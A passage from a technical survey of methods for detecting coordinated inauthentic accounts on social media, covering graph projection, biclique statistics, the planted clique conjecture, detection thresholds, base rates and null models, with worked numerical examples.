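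High synchronicity can be innocent, since many ordinary targets share a few crowded cells. CatchSync therefore compares each account with the lowest synchronicity possible at its level of normality, $n$:

$$s_{\min}=\frac{-Mn^2+2n-s_b}{1-Ms_b}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of cells and $s_b$ is the chance that two nodes drawn from the whole graph share a cell. CatchSync measures how far each account is above this limit and flags accounts whose distance is more than three standard deviations above the average.

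On Twitter, this uncovered about 3 million accounts that each followed exactly 20 others from the same group. In *Detecting Suspicious Following Behavior in Multimillion-Node Social Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014), the same team measured recall on accounts with telltale usernames, such as "Buy_" followed by two letters and two digits. CatchSync found 99.2% of these on Twitter and 96.7% on Weibo, while SpokEn found 46.5% and 27.9%. Operators who chose such obvious names may have been careless in other ways, so recall for better-disguised accounts could be much lower.

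CatchSync never checks whether two accounts share targets. Accounts that follow completely different obscure users can get the same scores. The method also needs ordinary accounts to have varied targets. In the larger example, ordinary targets are all about equally popular, so ordinary accounts would have high synchronicity too.

### Turning shared targets into links between accounts

Most research on influence operations compares accounts directly. Projection turns the account–target graph into a graph of accounts only, where two accounts are linked if they share targets. Multiplying the account–target matrix by its transpose gives a table of how many targets each pair of accounts shares, and the eigenvectors of that table are the singular vectors for accounts in the SVD of the original matrix.

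Pacheco and colleagues describe a general procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a trace that would be suspicious if many accounts shared it, such as reposting the same messages or posting the same images.
2. Build the account–target graph, leaving out accounts with too little activity.
3. Project it onto accounts, giving popular targets less weight, and keep only the strongest links.
4. Extract clusters, for instance by grouping all accounts connected by a chain of links.

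Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two accounts. For unweighted edges, it is the number of targets they share divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of targets each has. In the larger example, two controlled accounts share about 13 targets on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.36, while two ordinary accounts share about 0.2, which gives about 0.01.

Popular targets can dominate the projected graph, since a post that 5,000 accounts share links $5{,}000\times4{,}999/2$, or about 12.5 million, pairs of accounts. Weighting targets by inverse document frequency reduces their influence on the similarity scores. With 10,000 accounts, a target that 100 of them share has a weight of $\ln(10{,}000/100)$, or 4.6, and one that 5,000 share has a weight of 0.7. The weight appears in both accounts' vectors, so it is squared in the numerator of the cosine similarity, where the popular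 target adds about 1/44 as much as the rarer one. The 12.5 million pairs remain in the graph unless the analyst discards weak links.

Besides the username study, Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on four sets of Twitter data:

| Topic | What accounts shared | Links kept | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong protests | Images | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, for and against the protests |
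| 2018 US midterm elections | The same sequence of hashtags in a day | All | 1,809 accounts, in groups ranging from two accounts to several hundred |
| White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | Retweeted messages | Top 0.5% | Groups for and against the organisation |
| Cryptocurrencies | Posting in the same half-hours | Top 0.5% | Promoters of price-manipulation schemes, spammers and advertisers |

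The largest hashtag group on a single day had 404 accounts. They posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president after gun deaths. They were coordinated, but many probably belonged to real supporters of gun control who had let the app post for them. In two of the three case studies with bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

### What projection loses

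Suppose each pair among three accounts has ten posts in common. All three accounts may have acted on the same ten posts, or each pair may share a different ten. Projection gives the same triangle in both cases, although only the first contains a biclique of three accounts and ten posts. If each account in the first case also acted on ten posts that the other two didn't, every account would have 20 posts in both cases, and cosine similarity wouldn't distinguish the two cases either.

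Grouping accounts by chains of links loses even more information. If A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, all four end up in one cluster, even if A and D have nothing in common. SynchroTrap has the same weakness. An analyst can recover some of what projection lost by measuring the edge density between each cluster and its main targets in the original account–target graph.

The cut-off for links matters at least as much. The larger example has about 50 million pairs of accounts, and about 9 million of them share at least one target. Keeping the top 0.5% of those 9 million would leave about 45,000 links, but only 1,225 pairs consist of two controlled accounts. The rest would be chance overlaps, enough to join most of the 10,000 accounts into one cluster. Keeping only the top 0.001% of all possible pairs would leave 500 links, nearly all between controlled accounts. A percentile that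 works on one dataset can therefore fail on another, and any percentile returns some links even when no accounts are coordinating.

### Identical likes in Danish politics

The strictest cut-off links accounts only if their targets are identical. Jahn and Rendsvig (2023), in *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, applied this cut-off to likes, which outsiders can rarely study because platforms restrict the data. Twitter showed only the 100 latest likers of a tweet, so the researchers collected them repeatedly for 30 days. They recorded likes by 47,714 accounts on 13,243 tweets with the hashtag #dkpol, which is used for Danish politics.

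The researchers found 50 groups of at least 50 accounts with exactly the same likes, which together contained 27% of all accounts. Likes that the researchers had bought as a test ended up in groups of their own. The groups also showed up as tight clusters in a plot based on an SVD.

But most accounts in these groups had liked just one tweet in the dataset, and all 3,217 accounts in the largest group had liked the same one. A tweet that goes viral outside Danish politics would produce the same pattern. Jahn and Rendsvig argue that such large groups are unlikely to arise by chance, but their calculation uses made-up probabilities and treats matches as independent. They acknowledge that correlation doesn't prove coordination. Requiring several shared likes, as Pacheco and colleagues did with other actions, would remove most of these groups, but it would also miss sellers who use each account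 only once.

### Coordinated groups in the Israel–Hamas war

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the four-step procedure to 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023. They built five account–target graphs, one each for retweeted accounts, hashtags, links, words and images. They projected each graph, giving popular targets less weight, and kept only the top 0.001% of edges. They then combined the results and discarded groups of fewer than six accounts.

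This left 11 groups with 541 accounts in total. The accounts in each group were connected only by retweeting the same accounts or using the same words, often in copied messages. Shared links to websites connected none of them, but this is weak evidence that nobody coordinated that way, because the graph for those links covered only 227 accounts, compared with 159,120 in the retweet graph.

The largest group amplified accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Other groups copied a Quaker lobbying group's call for a ceasefire, asked for Starlink internet access in Gaza or retweeted a Muslim community's press office. Many groups openly supported a named organisation, so their coordination may not have been deceptive.

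Elmas and colleagues then examined 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. OpenAI's model GPT 5.2 classified 12 as misleading, and one of the researchers checked those 12 against outside fact-checks. The 12 posts came from only three groups, one of which promoted a fact-checking organisation and used less toxic language than ordinary users. The researchers did not report checking the other 179 posts, so some of those may also have been misleading. A group that copied a disputed claim about a hospital explosion wasn't counted among the three because too few of its members had retweeted the same posts.

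These differences affect which accounts a platform should remove. In a simulation, removing the nine accounts that had spread the most misleading posts eliminated 19% of the retweets those posts got from the groups. Removing up to 30 of the most active retweeters, without considering which posts were misleading, didn't fully stop the groups from amplifying even one misleading post.

### Combining actions and timing

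Merging all types of action into one graph, as that study did, has a drawback. An operator can add random actions of one type to blur the pattern in another. Multiplex methods keep a separate layer of links for each type and look for groups across the layers. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, do this with retweets, hashtags, mentions and links, and also take timing into account. In each layer, the link between accounts $u$ and $v$ has the weight

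$$w_{uv}=\sum_k\sum_{\Delta t}\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta t}}{n_k-1}.$$

The first sum runs over the targets $k$ that both accounts acted on, and $n_k$ is the number of accounts that acted on $k$. The second runs over the time gaps $\Delta t$ between one account's action and the other's next action on the same target. The weight falls as the gap grows, so no fixed window is needed, and it falls faster when $\beta$ is larger. Each layer has its own $\beta$, so retweets can require closer timing than hashtags.

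Dividing by $n_k-1$ also limits how much weight popular targets add. If every account acts once and timing is ignored, a target with 5,000 accounts adds a total weight of 2,500. Without the division, it would add about 12.5 million.

To choose $\beta$, the method tries many values and keeps the one with the highest modularity, a measure of how much denser the links are within groups than would be expected in a random network. It then groups the accounts with the Leiden algorithm, which also looks for high modularity but considers all the layers together.

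Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 labelled influence operations, using six performance measures. Five of the methods were their own multiplex version and its four separate layers. The table gives average ranks for some of the methods. An average rank of 1 would mean that a method came first on every operation.

| Method | Average rank by weighted precision | Average rank over all six measures |
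|---|---|---|
| Time-aware multiplex | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Same mentions within a short window | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Same hashtags within a short window | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Time-aware retweets only | 5.85 | 5.67 |
| Identical hashtag sequences | 13.35 | 12.94 |
| Number of shared retweets | 15.35 | 15.04 |

The results favour using timing, and the simple count of shared retweets came last on both rankings. A method based on one type of action can fail completely if an operation relies on another type, as counting shared retweets did on Iranian campaigns. But the multiplex method's lead is small, and a simpler method based on mentions did better over all six measures. Average ranks also don't show whether the best method was good enough to use.

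Weighted precision favours cautious methods more than its name suggests. If cluster $k$ has $n_k$ accounts and a fraction $p_k$ of them are coordinated, the measure is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_kp_k^2}{\sum_k n_kp_k},$$

leaving out clusters of one. This is the average precision of the clusters that coordinated accounts belong to. A method that split an operation with 50 accounts into 25 separate pairs would get a perfect score, and so would one that found a single pair and left the other 48 accounts on their own. The multiplex method's best clusters did tend to have high precision but low recall.

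The Leiden algorithm assigns even ordinary accounts with chance similarities to groups, so an analyst has to test which groups reflect more than chance. The comparison didn't include FRAUDAR, CopyCatch or any other direct search for dense blocks, so it doesn't show whether projection finds real influence operations better than those methods do.

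## How large a block must be to stand out from chance

Even accounts that act independently share some targets, because there are so many ways to choose a few accounts and a few targets. Suppose $N$ accounts and $T$ targets form a random graph in which each edge is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. This is the simplest null model, meaning a model of how accounts would behave without coordination. The expected number of bicliques with $a$ accounts and $b$ targets is

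$$\binom{N}{a}\binom{T}{b}p^{ab}.$$

The first two factors count the possible blocks, and the third is the chance that any given one is complete. For the larger example, with 10,000 accounts and 2,000 targets, the formula gives these numbers:

| Accounts | Targets they share | Expected by chance, $p=0.01$ | Expected by chance, $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 million | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 220 | 0.0000002 |
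| 5 | 2 | 16,600 | 0.000002 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.001 | $10^{-18}$ |

With the denser background, we expect about 16,600 sets of five accounts to share two targets by chance, but only about 0.001 to share three. The third target multiplies the number of possible blocks by 666 and the chance that each is complete by $0.01^5$, or $10^{-10}$. An analyst who required groups of five to share at least three targets would therefore see almost no chance groups in this graph. The 16,600 sets overlap heavily and come from about 7,300 pairs of targets, since a pair shared by seven accounts, for example, produces 21 sets of five.

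### Allowing for missing edges

For quasi-bicliques, the last factor becomes the probability that a block has an edge density of at least $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above $p$, that probability is roughly $e^{-ab\,D}$, where

$$D=\gamma\ln\frac{\gamma}{p}+(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{1-p}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how surprising it is for events of probability $p$ to happen at a rate of $\gamma$. When $\gamma=1$, it equals $\ln(1/p)$ and the formula for bicliques returns.

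The operator's block has 50 accounts, 20 targets and an edge density of 0.8, so $D$ is about 3.19 and the probability is about $e^{-3186}$. There are about $10^{183}$ ways to choose 50 accounts and 20 targets. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of blocks at least this dense, around $10^{-1200}$, so chance can't explain the block.

The number of possible blocks matters more when a block is sparser. A 50-by-20 block with 200 edges is about 60 standard deviations above the 10 edges expected there, which is overwhelming evidence if an analyst chose those accounts and targets in advance. It is weak evidence if the analyst found the block by searching the whole graph, because the number of such blocks expected by chance across the graph only falls below 1 at about 200 edges.

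Tolerating missing edges also makes chance blocks larger. Le, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs*, prove that in a random graph with $n$ accounts and $n$ targets, the largest quasi-biclique with equal sides has about $(2/D)\ln n$ nodes on each side, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the block's required density and the background density $p$. Lowering the required density from 1 to 0.8 has a larger effect when the background is denser, making each side about 1.4 times as long if $p=0.01$ and 3.6 times as long if $p=0.5$.

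### What fast searches find in noise

Le and colleagues also asked how well a fast method can find the largest bicliques that chance produces. Their greedy algorithm picks targets one at a time, without comparing them, and keeps only the accounts that acted on every target picked so far. How well it works depends on the biclique's shape.

In a graph with $n=2^{20}$ accounts (about a million), as many targets, and $p=1/2$, each target that greedy search adds halves the number of remaining accounts, so about 16 accounts are left after 16 targets. Counting suggests that the largest biclique with equal sides is about 32 by 32, twice the side length that greedy search reaches. Le and colleagues report that every known polynomial-time method stops at roughly the same point as greedy search. *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) proves a matching limit for online algorithms,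 which decide on each node in turn. Its result is for sets with no edges, which become bicliques when present and missing edges are swapped.

Now suppose the biclique must have 1,000 accounts. Any ten targets have about 1,024 accounts in common, so greedy search finds a 1,000-by-10 biclique almost at once. Eleven targets have 512 accounts in common on average, and the number varies too little for any choice of eleven to reach 1,000, so even an exhaustive search couldn't find a 1,000-by-11 biclique. Le and colleagues prove that greedy search is near-optimal whenever one side of the biclique is much larger than $\ln n$ but still a small part of the graph.

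In this example, the expected number of 1,000-by-11 bicliques is about $10^{200}$, although almost no graph contains one. The average is so high because a few extremely rare graphs contain enormous numbers of them. A large expected number therefore doesn't mean that a block is likely to arise by chance, though an expected number far below 1 does mean that it is unlikely to.

Many real operations leave strongly unbalanced blocks, such as the 83,208 accounts that followed 30 others on Tencent Weibo. Greedy search wouldn't find such blocks, because it picks targets arbitrarily and would miss the 30 followed accounts. The theorems also assume equal numbers of accounts and targets and a fixed $p$ as the graph grows. With $p=0.01$ and only thousands of nodes, the direct counts are more reliable.

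### Testing for a planted block

Statisticians study the operator's side of the problem by planting a block, meaning that they raise the edge probability inside a hidden set of accounts and targets. A test sees only the graph and must decide whether it contains a planted block. It can raise a false alarm or miss a block that is there. Depending on the block's size and strength, the problem falls into one of three regimes:

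- **Impossible:** no test is reliable, however long it runs.
- **Hard:** an exhaustive search detects the block, but no known fast test does.
- **Easy:** a fast test detects the block.

Three tests cover most cases. The scan test checks every block of the right size and reports a detection if the densest has more edges than noise could produce. The sum test only counts the edges in the whole graph. The spectral test checks for a singular value larger than noise could produce, as the SVD methods do.

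In the denser version of the larger example, the sum test is nearly useless, because the operator's block raises the total by less than two standard deviations. The scan test can detect a block of that size at an edge density of only about 0.2, by the count above. The spectral test comes close to that. According to the 2011 theorem on low-rank perturbations, a pattern emerges from the noise once its strength passes about

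$$\left(\text{actions per account}\times\text{accounts per target}\right)^{1/4},$$

using averages and assuming a small $p$. Here that is $(20\times100)^{1/4}$, or 6.7, which the block reaches at a density of about 0.22. The operator's block is well inside the easy regime, and an exhaustive search would gain almost nothing.

The formula has no separate term for platform size, so the spectral threshold would stay the same with a hundred times as many accounts and targets if activity per account and per target did not change. If the background probability stayed at 0.01 as the platform grew, an average account would act on 2,000 targets and the threshold would rise to 67. A complete 50-by-20 block has a strength of only about 32, so the spectral test would miss it. The scan test would still detect the block at a density of about 0.3, but no computer could run that test.

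### Bounds for dense account–target graphs

Chhor and Knight (2025), in *Optimal community detection in dense bipartite graphs*, worked out how far the probability inside a block must rise above $p$ before any test can detect it. For a block of $a$ accounts and $b$ targets, the smallest detectable increase $\delta^*$ satisfies

$$(\delta^*)^2\asymp p(1-p)\,\min\{\psi_1+\psi_2,\;\phi_1,\;\phi_2\},$$

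where $\asymp$ means equal up to a constant factor. The terms are

$$\psi_1=\frac1a\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{b^2}\ln\!\left(e\tbinom{N}{a}\right)\right),\qquad \phi_1=\frac{N}{a^2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{b^2}\right),$$

and $\psi_2$ and $\phi_2$ are the same with accounts and targets swapped. Each $\phi$ term counts only if the fraction in front of its logarithm is below a constant.

The $\psi$ terms account for searching among many possible blocks. To reach this limit, Chhor and Knight replace the scan with a test that tries every set of $a$ accounts and adds up how unusually popular each target is among them, ignoring targets below a cut-off. The test doesn't have to try every set of targets, but in the larger example it must still try about $10^{135}$ sets of accounts.

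The $\phi$ terms matter for large blocks, which shift the totals of whole rows and columns. If the background probability is 0.1 and the block has 500 accounts and 200 targets, the formula gives an increase of about 0.013, from 10% to 11.3%. Such a block adds about 1,300 edges, close to one standard deviation of the total. For blocks this large, counting all the edges does as well as any test, up to a constant factor.

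For the operator's smaller block, the formula gives $\delta^*$ of about 0.07, well below the 0.2 or so that the scan test needs. They differ because the theorem's lower limit on what tests can detect holds for any $p$, but the proof that a test reaches that limit requires a dense background. Under that condition, noise is unlikely to contain a 50-by-20 block with no edges, whereas at $p=0.01$ it contains vast numbers of them. Chhor and Knight leave sparse graphs to future work, although most account–target graphs are sparse.

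The tests also require the analyst to know $p$, which nobody knows in practice. If the analyst estimated $p$ from the total number of edges in the same graph, the sum test could never detect anything, because the estimate would include the operator's edges. The search over sets of accounts also requires the block's dimensions. An analyst who doesn't know them could try many sizes and correct for the number of attempts, which works for some older tests but would make this one less than optimal.

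### Why researchers think the hard regime is real

Most of the evidence that no fast test can detect certain detectable blocks comes from the planted clique problem. In this problem, the graph contains only accounts, and each pair is linked with probability 1/2, except that $k$ hidden accounts are all linked to one another, forming a clique. For large $n$, the biggest clique arising by chance among $n$ accounts has about $2\log_2 n$ members, so an exhaustive search can detect any larger one. Fast methods are known to work only when $k$ is at least some constant times $\sqrt n$. With a billion accounts, $2\log_2 n$ is about 60 and $\sqrt n$ is about 32,000.

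The planted clique conjecture is that this gap is permanent, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect or find the clique if $k\le n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some constant $\varepsilon>0$. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) presented an encryption scheme that is secure if a version of the conjecture and a second assumption both hold.

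Researchers have lowered the constant in front of $\sqrt n$, but have not improved on the square root itself. A message-passing method from 2015 finds cliques of about $0.61\sqrt n$ accounts in time close to $n^2$. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, reached $0.33\sqrt n$ in the time it takes to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices. Their method counts small patterns of links, with a plus sign for each link that is present and a minus sign for each that is missing. Smaller constants are possible but take more time, about $n^{3.25}$ for a clique of $0.15\sqrt n$ accounts.

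The evidence for the conjecture is these decades of failure, together with proofs that particular kinds of algorithm can't do better. One kind computes a low-degree polynomial of the links. Counting all links has degree 1, and counting triangles has degree 3. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys how the lowest degree that solves a problem is used to predict its difficulty. Kunisky and Mao list similar limits for other families, including one called sum-of-squares, where the known proofs don't quite cover every clique smaller than $\sqrt n$. None of this rules out a better algorithm outside these families.

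Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved that several versions of the conjecture are equivalent. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time test can beat guessing by much more than $k^2/n$ when telling the two kinds of graph apart. Counting all the links achieves roughly this advantage.

Peeters's proof of NP-completeness relies on specially built graphs, while the planted clique conjecture is about typical random graphs. If P equalled NP, the conjecture would be false, since a clique is quick to check. But even if P differs from NP, planted cliques could still be easy to find.

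The two also differ in how long the hard cases take to solve. Trying every group of about $2\log_2 n$ accounts finds a planted clique in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 therefore did not affect the conjecture. It did remove the support for a worst-case result that Computational Complexity listed as a consequence of the hypothesis: the exponent of $n$ in the time needed to find a clique of size $k$ must grow in proportion to $k$.

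Researchers have used the conjecture to show that detecting some kinds of planted block is also hard. For account–target graphs, Chhor and Knight only conjecture a gap between exhaustive and fast tests, and they call proving it an open problem.

### Scores for pairs of accounts

The graphs so far ignore timing. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues apply the same theory to a matrix with a score for each pair of accounts. For two accounts that acted on the same items, a null model gives a p-value, meaning the chance that independent accounts would act at least as close together in time. The score is

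$$Y=-\ln(\text{p-value})-1.$$

For a pair of independent accounts, the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 3.6. If $k$ of the $n$ accounts coordinate, the scores for pairs among them have a higher mean, $\mu$, which Iannucci and colleagues call the signal strength. These scores form a $k\times k$ block.

The sum test adds up all the scores. The group's $k(k-1)/2$ pairs raise the total by $\mu$ each, and this equals one standard deviation of the noise when

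$$\mu_{\text{sum}}=\frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}.$$

In noise, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is about $2\sqrt n$, and the spectral test looks for a larger one. The group contributes a pattern of strength $\mu(k-1)$, which becomes visible once it exceeds $\sqrt n$, so

$$\mu_{\text{spec}}=\frac{\sqrt n}{k-1}.$$

The scan test tries every group of $k$ accounts and takes the highest total score. It works above

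$$\mu_{\text{scan}}=2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/k)}{k-1}}.$$

Finally, no test of any kind is reliable below

$$\mu_{\text{IT}}=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\;\frac{\sqrt2\,n}{k^2}\right\}.$$

These are the boundaries for 10,000 accounts:

| Accounts in the group | No reliable test below | Scan test | Spectral test | Sum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.809 | 1.14 | 5.26 | 37.2 |
| 50 | 0.465 | 0.658 | 2.04 | 5.77 |
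| 200 | 0.198 | 0.280 | 0.503 | 0.355 |
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.155 | 0.200 | 0.057 |

A group of 50 therefore needs a signal $\mu$ of at least 0.465 for any test to detect it reliably, and at least 2.04 for the two fast tests to do so. The geometric mean of the p-values is 0.37 for independent pairs. Within the group, it would have to fall to 0.23 for the signal to reach 0.465, and to 0.05 for it to reach 2.04. A p-value of 0.23 is unremarkable for a single pair, but the group has 1,225 pairs. In noise, the highest total score among the $10^{135}$ possible groups of 50 is at most about 806, and the real group's expected total passes that when $\mu$ is 0.658.

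Reliability here refers to the sum of a test's false-alarm and miss probabilities. Below 0.465, that sum is at least 0.34 for every test. A test that ignored the data would have a sum of 1, so this bound alone doesn't rule out useful detection. For small groups, however, requiring a different error level barely changes the boundary. Between 0.465 and 0.658, nobody has proved whether a reliable test exists.

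For a group of 50 accounts, the range from 0.658 to 2.04 is "hard" only in the sense that the sum and spectral tests fail there, and another fast test might succeed. When a group has fewer than $\sqrt n$ accounts (here $\sqrt n = 100$), the planted clique conjecture rules out fast tests only for signals of order $1/\ln n$ or lower, which is far below the spectral boundary. For groups larger than $\sqrt n$, the conjecture rules out every polynomial-time test at signals far enough below $\mu_{\text{sum}}$.

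Detecting a group of 500 has no hard regime, because adding up all the scores works as soon as any test does. But this test shows only that some accounts are coordinating, not which ones. The known fast methods for finding the members need a signal around the spectral boundary, more than three times higher than the sum needs. A platform that wants to remove the accounts has to identify them, so the spectral boundary is more useful for large groups. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies the same conjectured gap between detecting a planted dense block and finding its members, for blocks with many more than $\sqrt n$ nodes.

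The sum test is also very sensitive to errors in the null model. At its boundary, the group raises the average score over all 50 million pairs by only 0.00014. An error of that size per pair in the null model would be as large as the signal. On real data, the null models that Iannucci and colleagues tried were typically off by more than this.

### Combining several kinds of action

An operator whose accounts repost, reply and share links together leaves a block in each kind of action. Suppose there are $M$ kinds, each with the same signal $\mu$ and independent scores. Adding a pair's scores gives a mean of $M\mu$ inside the group, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to $\sqrt M$. After rescaling, the signal is

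$$\frac{M\mu}{\sqrt M}=\sqrt M\,\mu,$$

so every boundary falls by a factor of $1/\sqrt M$. With four kinds of action, a group of 50 would need a signal of 1.02 in each for the spectral test, instead of 2.04. A group with a signal of 0.3 in each of three kinds is below the limit for any test in each one separately, but its combined signal is 0.52, which is above that limit.

The gain depends on the operator using all $M$ kinds of action. If the group coordinates in only one, the others add only noise and the combined signal is $\mu/\sqrt M$, so combining four kinds halves the signal. Iannucci and colleagues assume that the signal is equal across kinds and that every pair has a score in each kind. On real operations, they found a smaller gain than the formula predicts.

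### What the independence assumptions leave out

The figure of $10^{-1200}$ for the operator's block is the expected number of such blocks if every account acts independently and with the same probability on every target. It is not the probability that the accounts are innocent. Fifty members of a fan club who each like 80% of the club's 20 posts would produce the same figure. The model's assumptions also fail when some targets are more popular than others, even if the accounts have no common interest.

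The null models for pair scores can allow for some of this, such as the hours when each account is active. The boundaries still assume that pair scores are independent, that there is one uniform group of known size, and that every pair has a score. Real operations often have several subgroups, and many pairs of accounts have no items in common. Iannucci and colleagues give such pairs a score of 0, which makes the boundaries approximate.

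Independence between pairs is especially doubtful, because each account belongs to $n-1$ of them. If the null model misjudges one account's habits, all of that account's scores shift together. Suppose there are 10,000 independent accounts, and each has its own error that is added to all of its scores. Even if these errors have a standard deviation of only 0.02, compared with 1 for the scores, together they form a pattern of strength 200, twice the minimum the spectral test can detect. The largest eigenvalue would rise from about 200 to about 250, and the test would report a coordinated group where none exists.

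## Measuring how often ordinary users are flagged

When a flawed null model causes a detector to report a group that doesn't exist, every account in it is a false positive. The damage depends on how rare coordinated accounts are. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are coordinated, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 800 coordinated accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, so its precision is about 7%.

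If a share $\pi$ of all accounts is coordinated, a detector with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ has

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

To reach 90% precision in this example, the detector could flag at most 89 ordinary accounts. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. The table shows how precision changes with the share of coordinated accounts if recall stays at 80%.

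| Share of accounts that are coordinated | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 1% | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

### How rare coordinated accounts are

In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) collected four Twitter discussions in which Twitter had already identified a state operation. Even in these discussions, coordinated accounts made up between 0.05% and 0.30% of the total.

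| Discussion | Accounts | Coordinated share | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, early 2021 | 450,000 | 0.30% | 90% |
| Hong Kong, spring 2020 | 970,000 | 0.21% | 63% |
| US presidential debates, October 2020 | 110,000 | 0.05% | 31% |
| Black Lives Matter, June 2016 | 70,000 | 0.17% | 13% |

The last column shows the precision of the paper's own detector, averaged over all levels of recall. This detector groups accounts by their hashtags and by weak warning signs such as an empty profile. On the Black Lives Matter data, it did 76 times better than flagging accounts at random, but about seven in eight of the accounts it flagged weren't on Twitter's list.

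Twitter's list only includes accounts that Twitter found, so the true shares may be higher. But Smith and colleagues chose these discussions because an operation was active in them, and most discussions probably have a smaller share. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* reported a similar share for the 2019 UK election, labelling 1,192 of 205,277 retweeters (0.6%) as coordinated. It labelled every account connected by the top 1% of similarity links, so its figure depends on that cut-off and is weak evidence of the true share.

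Coordinated accounts are common in some settings. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 Chinese-language coordinated accounts that posted 495 million times on X between May 2024 and March 2026. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how common coordination is for the particular topic, language and period, since a detector that works well where there is a lot of spam may be useless in an ordinary political discussion.

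Coordinated accounts often make up a much larger share of test datasets than of real discussions. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, built retweet networks from a widely used collection of state operations. Coordinated accounts made up 51% of the Spanish network (140 of 275) but less than 0.1% of one Russian network (7 of 10,141). By the formula above, a detector with 99% precision on the Spanish network could, with the same recall and false-positive rate, have 7% precision on a platform where one account in a thousand is coordinated.

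### When some targets are popular

The simplest null model, in which every edge is equally likely, can underestimate chance overlaps enormously. With 10,000 accounts, 2,000 targets and an edge probability of 0.01, we expect only about 0.001 sets of five accounts to share three targets. Now suppose that 20 of the targets each draw 20% of the accounts, and that the others draw slightly fewer than before, so the total number of edges stays at 200,000. The popular targets alone produce about

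$$\binom{10{,}000}{5}\binom{20}{3}\,0.2^{15}\approx3\times10^{10}$$

sets of five accounts that share three targets. An analyst who estimated the edge probability from the total would still get 0.01, and would think that even one such set was very unlikely to be innocent.

A better null model, called a configuration model, keeps each account's activity and each target's popularity and randomises only who acted on what. One version shuffles the real graph while keeping every account's and target's edge count exactly the same. The Curveball algorithm, for example, repeatedly picks two accounts and randomly trades targets that only one of them has. Another version, the bipartite configuration model, gives each possible edge a probability, chosen so that the edge counts match the real ones on average. If accounts $a$ and $b$ act on target $j$ with probabilities $p_{aj}$ and $p_{bj}$, they share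 it with probability $p_{aj}p_{bj}$. Combining these probabilities over all targets gives the exact chance of any number of shared targets, without shuffling.

An analyst can then project the graph onto accounts and keep only the links that chance would rarely produce, which gives a statistically validated projection. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) proposed this partly because the usual thresholds for keeping links are arbitrary. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) used the same approach to link communities on Reddit and Moltbook that shared more users than expected. Without it, very active users would have created spurious links.

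Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derive a simple approximation that shows how much popularity matters. For two accounts with $d_a$ and $d_b$ actions, the expected number of shared targets in a sparse graph is about

$$\frac{d_ad_b}{T}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar k^2}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of targets, and $\bar k$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the number of accounts per target. If every target is equally popular, the bracket equals 1. In the example with 20 popular targets it is about 4.6, so two accounts with 20 actions each share 0.93 targets on average instead of 0.2. Sharing four or more has a probability of about 0.013, but a test that ignored popularity would put it at 0.00003. If all 10,000 accounts had 20 actions, about 650,000 ordinary pairs would pass as one-in-30,000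 coincidences.

Catalano and Mantegna measured this effect on data about genomes, international trade and recipes, using exact shuffling as the reference. On the trade data, exact shuffling validated 672 links between countries. A test that ignored the popularity of products validated the same links and 860 more. On the recipe data, where the counterpart of popularity hardly varies, that test added no false links. The bipartite configuration model added no false links on any of the three datasets, but it missed 32% to 57% of the links that exact shuffling validated, because it lets the totals vary, which makes chance overlaps more variable. None of these networks came from social media, where popularity often varies much more.

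### Activity can look like similarity

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) applied a configuration model to nine state operations on Twitter. They compared accounts by the cosine similarity of their retweets, hashtags and links, giving rarer items more weight. Pairs of accounts that used ten hashtags each had a median similarity of about 0.2 by chance. At 500 hashtags each, the median was above 0.9, because very active accounts use most of the popular hashtags.

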